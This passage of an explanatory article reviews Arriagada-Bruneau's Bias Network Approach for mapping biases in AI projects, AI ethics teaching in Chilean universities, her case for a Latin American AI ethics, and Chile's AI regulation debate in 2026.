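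This advice is broad, and a team could agree with all of it without knowing what to do next. Her academic papers are more specific.

### A map of biases for designers

The Bias Network Approach is a guided conversation that produces a map. Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues designed it for AI developers, who may have no training in ethics. It also needs "prompters", who ask the developers questions without telling them what to do. At least one prompter should have technical training in AI, and the others should come from fields such as philosophy or the social sciences.

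In the paper's appendix, Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues divide the work into three stages:

- **Preparation.** The developers describe their experience, the project's aims, its data and its intended use. The prompters study the project and its social context, then write open questions that don't lead the team towards an answer.
- **Intervention.** The prompters interview the developers about each stage of the project and draw a map of the biases that come up, with lines to their causes and effects.
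- **Follow-up.** The developers use the findings in their design choices and keep a record of their decisions and reasons. They can call the prompters back if new questions arise.

The causes on the map are either decisions, made by the team or by an outsider such as a government, or material limitations, such as a shortage of data or staff. A line can show a direct cause or a more indirect influence. The map also separates effects on the model before anyone uses it from effects on the wider system afterwards.

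The hospital waiting-list project shows why the lines on the map matter. Health services could refuse data requests that would take too much time, so the team accepted whatever it could get and then kept only the longer diagnoses. The map traces the resulting sampling and labelling biases partly to the same shortage of data, while a checklist might present them as separate problems.

### What the waiting-list team noticed

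Three members of that team took part in the pilot: a researcher in applied mathematics and healthcare AI, a computer engineer, and a dentist with expertise in medical informatics. The paper's three authors, an ethicist, an informatics engineer and a sociologist, acted as prompters. In a two-hour session, they asked how the team had formulated the problem, how this had affected data collection, and whether the team had considered biases described in the research literature. Two of the developers discussed the results in a second, 90-minute session.

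The developers recognised that limits they didn't control had led to several of their choices. "We had to beg," one said of the data requests. They also saw that their length rule did not affect all specialities equally, since medical diagnoses averaged 42 words and dental ones 28.

Much of what the developers had missed was outside the model. They had trained a few experts in the health ministry's statistics department, but the other people involved in introducing the model knew little about it. One developer concluded that the team should study the public health system and how the model would affect it. Another said that engineers working on medical problems must check how well their data represent the field.

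The developers liked the method. One found thinking about bias "pretty overwhelming" because each bias led to more, and said the map helped them not get lost. Another most valued having an outsider ask the questions. This developer wanted to use the method when designing experiments and to publish the biases a team can't remove.

Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues don't expect these results to generalise. They studied one small team, which they chose partly because it already had ethical concerns. They also applied the method to a finished model, although ideally it starts with the project. The method takes about eight hours per prompter and three hours for the developer team.

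The people who invented the method also ran the sessions and analysed the interviews, so the developers may have been polite. The study also had no comparison group, and a good conversation without a map might have worked just as well.

### Would reflection change the product?

Companies don't have to use the Bias Network Approach, or change their products after using it. The pilot study doesn't report any change to the waiting-list model resulting from the sessions.

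Some other research suggests that guided reflection can affect design. *Machine learning for precision medicine* describes group exercises in which developers imagined themselves as patients affected by their own tools. The developers became more aware of the people their decisions affected, and the researchers concluded that this could motivate them to reconsider a design. But the evidence covers only what developers say and think during an exercise, and managers facing deadlines may have other priorities.

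Voluntary methods also tend to attract the people who need them least. Arriagada Bruneau and Arias cite two studies, one of them Chilean, in which many developers agreed that ethics mattered but didn't see ethical principles as part of their daily work. Such developers are unlikely to volunteer for three hours of questions about bias.

The objection therefore seems right about the method on its own, but it is weaker if a customer or regulator requires the results. A health ministry could refuse to buy a model until the developers had supplied their map and said, for each problem on it, whether they had fixed it, couldn't fix it or had decided to accept it. The waiting-list team could have changed its rule on length and added a way to report errors, but it could not have forced data sharing on the six health services that didn't agree to its request.

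In her 2025 article, Arriagada Bruneau also calls for regulation that requires audits. She describes how companies in Chile's AI debate offered voluntary ethical principles as a substitute for strict rules, a practice critics called "ethics washing". A company could misuse her method in the same way, by holding the sessions and publicising them without changing anything.

### Ethics in Chilean degree programmes

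If developers think ethics is someone else's job, their education may be part of the reason. Arriagada Bruneau and Arias examined the curricula that 37 Chilean universities had posted online by 1 November 2023. Their study covered programmes with an AI or data component, from computer engineering to robotics and video game development, but excluded doctorates and technical institutes.

| Level | Programmes examined | Programmes listing an AI ethics course |
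|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | 47 | 8 (17%) |
| Master's | 24 | 4 (17%) |

These figures measure what universities declare, which may differ from what they teach. They would miss a lecturer who spends two weeks on bias in a machine-learning course. Arriagada Bruneau and Arias acknowledge this and ask readers to interpret the results cautiously. The count is also three years old, and universities may have added courses since.

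They recommend combining an ethics course in every degree with ethics teaching in technical courses, so that ethical questions come up in introductory courses and again when students write code and train models. With the ethics course alone, students might meet the subject only once. Only adding a little ethics to technical courses risks students seeing it as an optional extra.

Their proposals draw on data feminism, a way of studying who holds power over data, who is missing from it and who benefits from its use. They take the name from a 2020 book by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein. One of their teaching cases is COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. Arriagada Bruneau and Arias want students to go beyond comparing its error rates for Black and white defendants, where a technical class might stop, and ask why there is more data on Black defendants and how heavier policing of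 some neighbourhoods contributed to this. Students would then try to design a fairer risk model.

They also suggest debates, readings by authors from different backgrounds, and courses that engineers teach with people from fields such as sociology or philosophy. They want developers to begin the design of a system with the questions of groups that are usually left out.

This last idea raises a problem that Louise Antony called the bias paradox. The philosopher Sandra Harding argued that people in disadvantaged positions often have a less distorted view of the social conditions that affect them. But feminist philosophers, including Harding, also hold that all knowledge comes from a particular social position and is therefore partial. If so, it's hard to see how anyone could establish that one group's view is less distorted than another's.

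Arriagada Bruneau and Arias adopt a solution from the philosopher Kristina Rolin. People can compare claims without a perfectly neutral viewpoint because, in any context, they share assumptions that stand until someone gives a good reason to doubt them. For example, engineers might assume that short medical records contain little useful information. A dentist could challenge this by showing what short dental records contain, but the dentist has to justify the challenge too.

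On this view, the testimony of an excluded group is a reason to re-examine an assumption, but it doesn't automatically settle whether the assumption is wrong. Hiring one person from the group isn't enough either. Arriagada Bruneau and Arias cite Kristen Intemann's argument that a community gains this kind of insight through collective critical thinking.

All this is a reasonable basis for a course, but the paper doesn't test it on students. It is unknown whether graduates would build fairer systems.

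### Her case for a Latin American ethics of AI

Arriagada Bruneau's advice to lawmakers starts from a criticism of principlism, which bases AI ethics on general principles such as autonomy, transparency and fairness. In the 2025 article, she argues that these principles are too abstract and do not account for the conditions that determine how AI affects a particular region. Following the philosopher Jonathan Piedra, she adds that they define justice, privacy and responsibility in individualist terms and leave out the more communal ideas of Indigenous and Afro-descendant societies. One alternative Piedra proposes is *Sumak Kawsay*, or "good living", a moral tradition from Ecuador and Bolivia that emphasises interdependence and harmony with nature.

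Suppose a company wants data on how much water each household in a village uses. Under an individualist view of privacy, it needs each household's consent, but under a communal view the village might also have a say, because the data could affect everyone's claim to the water.

She also thinks discussions of diversity in AI focus on gender at the expense of disability, ethnicity, class and language. Chile does poorly even on gender. She cites a 2024 regional index in which women made up 14% of the country's 1,115 AI researchers, compared with 26% in Cuba.

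Her main demand is that affected communities help define the problem, judge whether AI is a suitable solution and identify the risks. She also wants audits that examine several kinds of disadvantage together, and automated decisions that people can explain, reproduce and scrutinise publicly.

Her example of what goes wrong without this is Sistema Alerta Niñez, a Chilean system that uses predictive models to identify children whose rights may be at risk. She draws on a project by the researchers and activists Paz Peña and Joana Varón, who mapped 24 public-sector systems in six Latin American countries and criticised this one for surveilling and criminalising poverty. An ordinary bias audit would check whether the model is equally accurate for different groups of children. She takes from Peña and Varón questions that come before such an audit, including whether the state should use the model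 at all. This is probably the best part of her argument, because making the model more accurate would not settle that question.

The article is less clear about what a Latin American law would include that a European one doesn't. Transparency and audits are not unique to the region. Communities also disagree among themselves, and she doesn't explain who should decide when they do.

### The case for shared standards

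International standards have more to offer than her criticism suggests. Keith Norambuena (2026), in *Ética y Responsabilidad en la IA*, describes the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's 193 member states, including Latin American ones, adopted in 2021. Its core values include diversity, inclusion and a flourishing environment, and it calls for many different parties to take part in governing AI. It is not purely individualist, although a government can sign it without acting on it.

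Shared standards also have practical advantages for a small country. Keith Norambuena mentions the "Brussels effect", in which European rules become international standards in practice. A foreign supplier might ignore a test that only Chile required, but would find it harder to ignore one that many countries used. Regulators could also compare results, and Chile wouldn't have to pay to develop every test itself.

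The two positions are partly compatible. An international standard could require developers to report error rates by group, while each country decided which groups to include and how to consult them. Chile could add Indigenous people or residents of remote areas. That wouldn't fully satisfy Arriagada Bruneau, who wants the region to create its own ethical frameworks as well as adapt foreign ones.

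### Is local development enough?

Latam-GPT, the regional language model whose ethics group Arriagada Bruneau leads, may be what she is asking for. Building a model in Latin America gives researchers there more control over its data and purpose, and could make the region less dependent on foreign companies.

But a local model can leave people out too. If its developers relied mostly on newspapers, court rulings and university theses, it would learn mainly from educated people writing in Spanish or Portuguese. It might represent speakers of Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche people, almost as poorly as an American model does.

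In the waiting-list project, a Chilean team used Chilean data to work on a local problem, but still overlooked the people who would use its model. More local data doesn't guarantee better performance. Further training on Chilean survey answers gave mixed results for Llama-13b.

Developing AI locally addresses her concern about dependence better than her concern about participation. By her standards, Latam-GPT should also be judged on whether affected communities helped decide its purpose, and whether they can report problems and get them corrected. Her role in the project lets her press for this, but it also makes her poorly placed to evaluate the project independently.

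### Chilean practice in late 2026

Chile had not adopted most of these safeguards by late 2026. El Mostrador's *Chile y OpenAI ante el desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial*, an opinion column from 21 November 2026, notes that the country has no common rules requiring audits of high-risk systems or disclosure when they influence a public decision.

An AI bill that Gabriel Boric's government presented in May 2024 would fill part of this gap. As Keith Norambuena explains, it sorts systems into four levels of risk. It would ban those with unacceptable risk, including systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age or disability. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those that affect health or fundamental rights, would have to assess risks, manage their data properly, be transparent and provide human oversight. These duties overlap with Arriagada Bruneau's demands for audits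 and transparency, but the ones Keith Norambuena describes don't give affected communities a role in deciding whether to build a system.

The duties may also change. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported in August that the government of José Antonio Kast, Boric's successor, planned to replace the bill's whole text. The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the original "incongruent" and criticised its European focus on risks and prohibitions. The new version would look to countries such as the United States and Singapore and aim to encourage investment. In *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley*, Corvalán (2026) reported experts' warnings that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

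In November the bill was still moving through the Senate, and the government was preparing its changes. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026) reported that the stated aim was a rule proportional to each technology's context and actual impact. La Tribuna's *Chile avanza hacia una ley que podría prohibir usos de la inteligencia* (2026) described fines of up to 20,000 UTM, a Chilean tax unit that rises with inflation, and restrictions on systems that threaten fundamental rights.

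Arriagada Bruneau also objects to copying European rules uncritically, but for a different reason. Replacing a European model with an American or Singaporean one would still mean importing a framework, and it wouldn't give poor or disabled Chileans any more say.

Public bodies already use algorithms. Experts quoted in El Mostrador's *El Estado usa algoritmos que nadie fiscaliza* (2026) said the problem was a lack of transparency, audits and clear responsibility, not their use. Puranoticia's *Consejo para la Transparencia alerta sobre la IA y los algoritmos* (2026) reports that in November, Chile's Transparency Council warned of opacity when automated systems influence who receives subsidies or social benefits.

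Even the Comptroller General's office, which oversees public administration, has faced this criticism over the data and AI centre it created. In El Mostrador's *Contraloría y algoritmos* (2026), the lawyer Catherine Muñoz Gutiérrez points out that the resolution creating the centre never mentions bias, disproportionate impact or false positives. It also has no mechanism for controlling harm so far.

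False positives matter for a body like this. Suppose a model checks 10,000 public contracts, 100 of which are irregular. If it flags 90 of those and 5% of the 9,900 sound ones, or 495, about 85% of the flagged contracts are sound. If small municipalities keep worse records, their staff might face more than their share of needless investigations. The resolution doesn't require the centre to check for this, though the centre could adopt safeguards later.

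El Dínamo's *Investigadores* (2026) reports the proposal that best answers the objection about voluntary ethics, a call for companies to demonstrate that their hiring software doesn't discriminate. The article centres on the work of Pedro Cea Saavedra, a Chilean lawyer who studied an American case in which one program rejected the same applicant in more than a hundred hiring processes. When the applicant sued, a court denied access to the supplier's internal tests for bias. Applicants can hardly prove discrimination without such evidence, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company that has it.

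Chile's new data protection law would help a little by giving people a right to object to automated decisions that significantly affect them, though this right is less useful to applicants who never learn why a program rejected them. The law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but the government proposed a year's delay, and a Senate committee unanimously approved the proposal in general terms in October. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) says the delay is meant to give companies and public bodies more time to adapt.

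A law that required suppliers to prove their programs don't discriminate would need to define discrimination precisely. Fairness criteria can conflict, so a supplier could otherwise choose one that its program passes. Lawmakers would also have to say which groups the test must cover and how suppliers should test for discrimination against applicants who don't disclose a disability.
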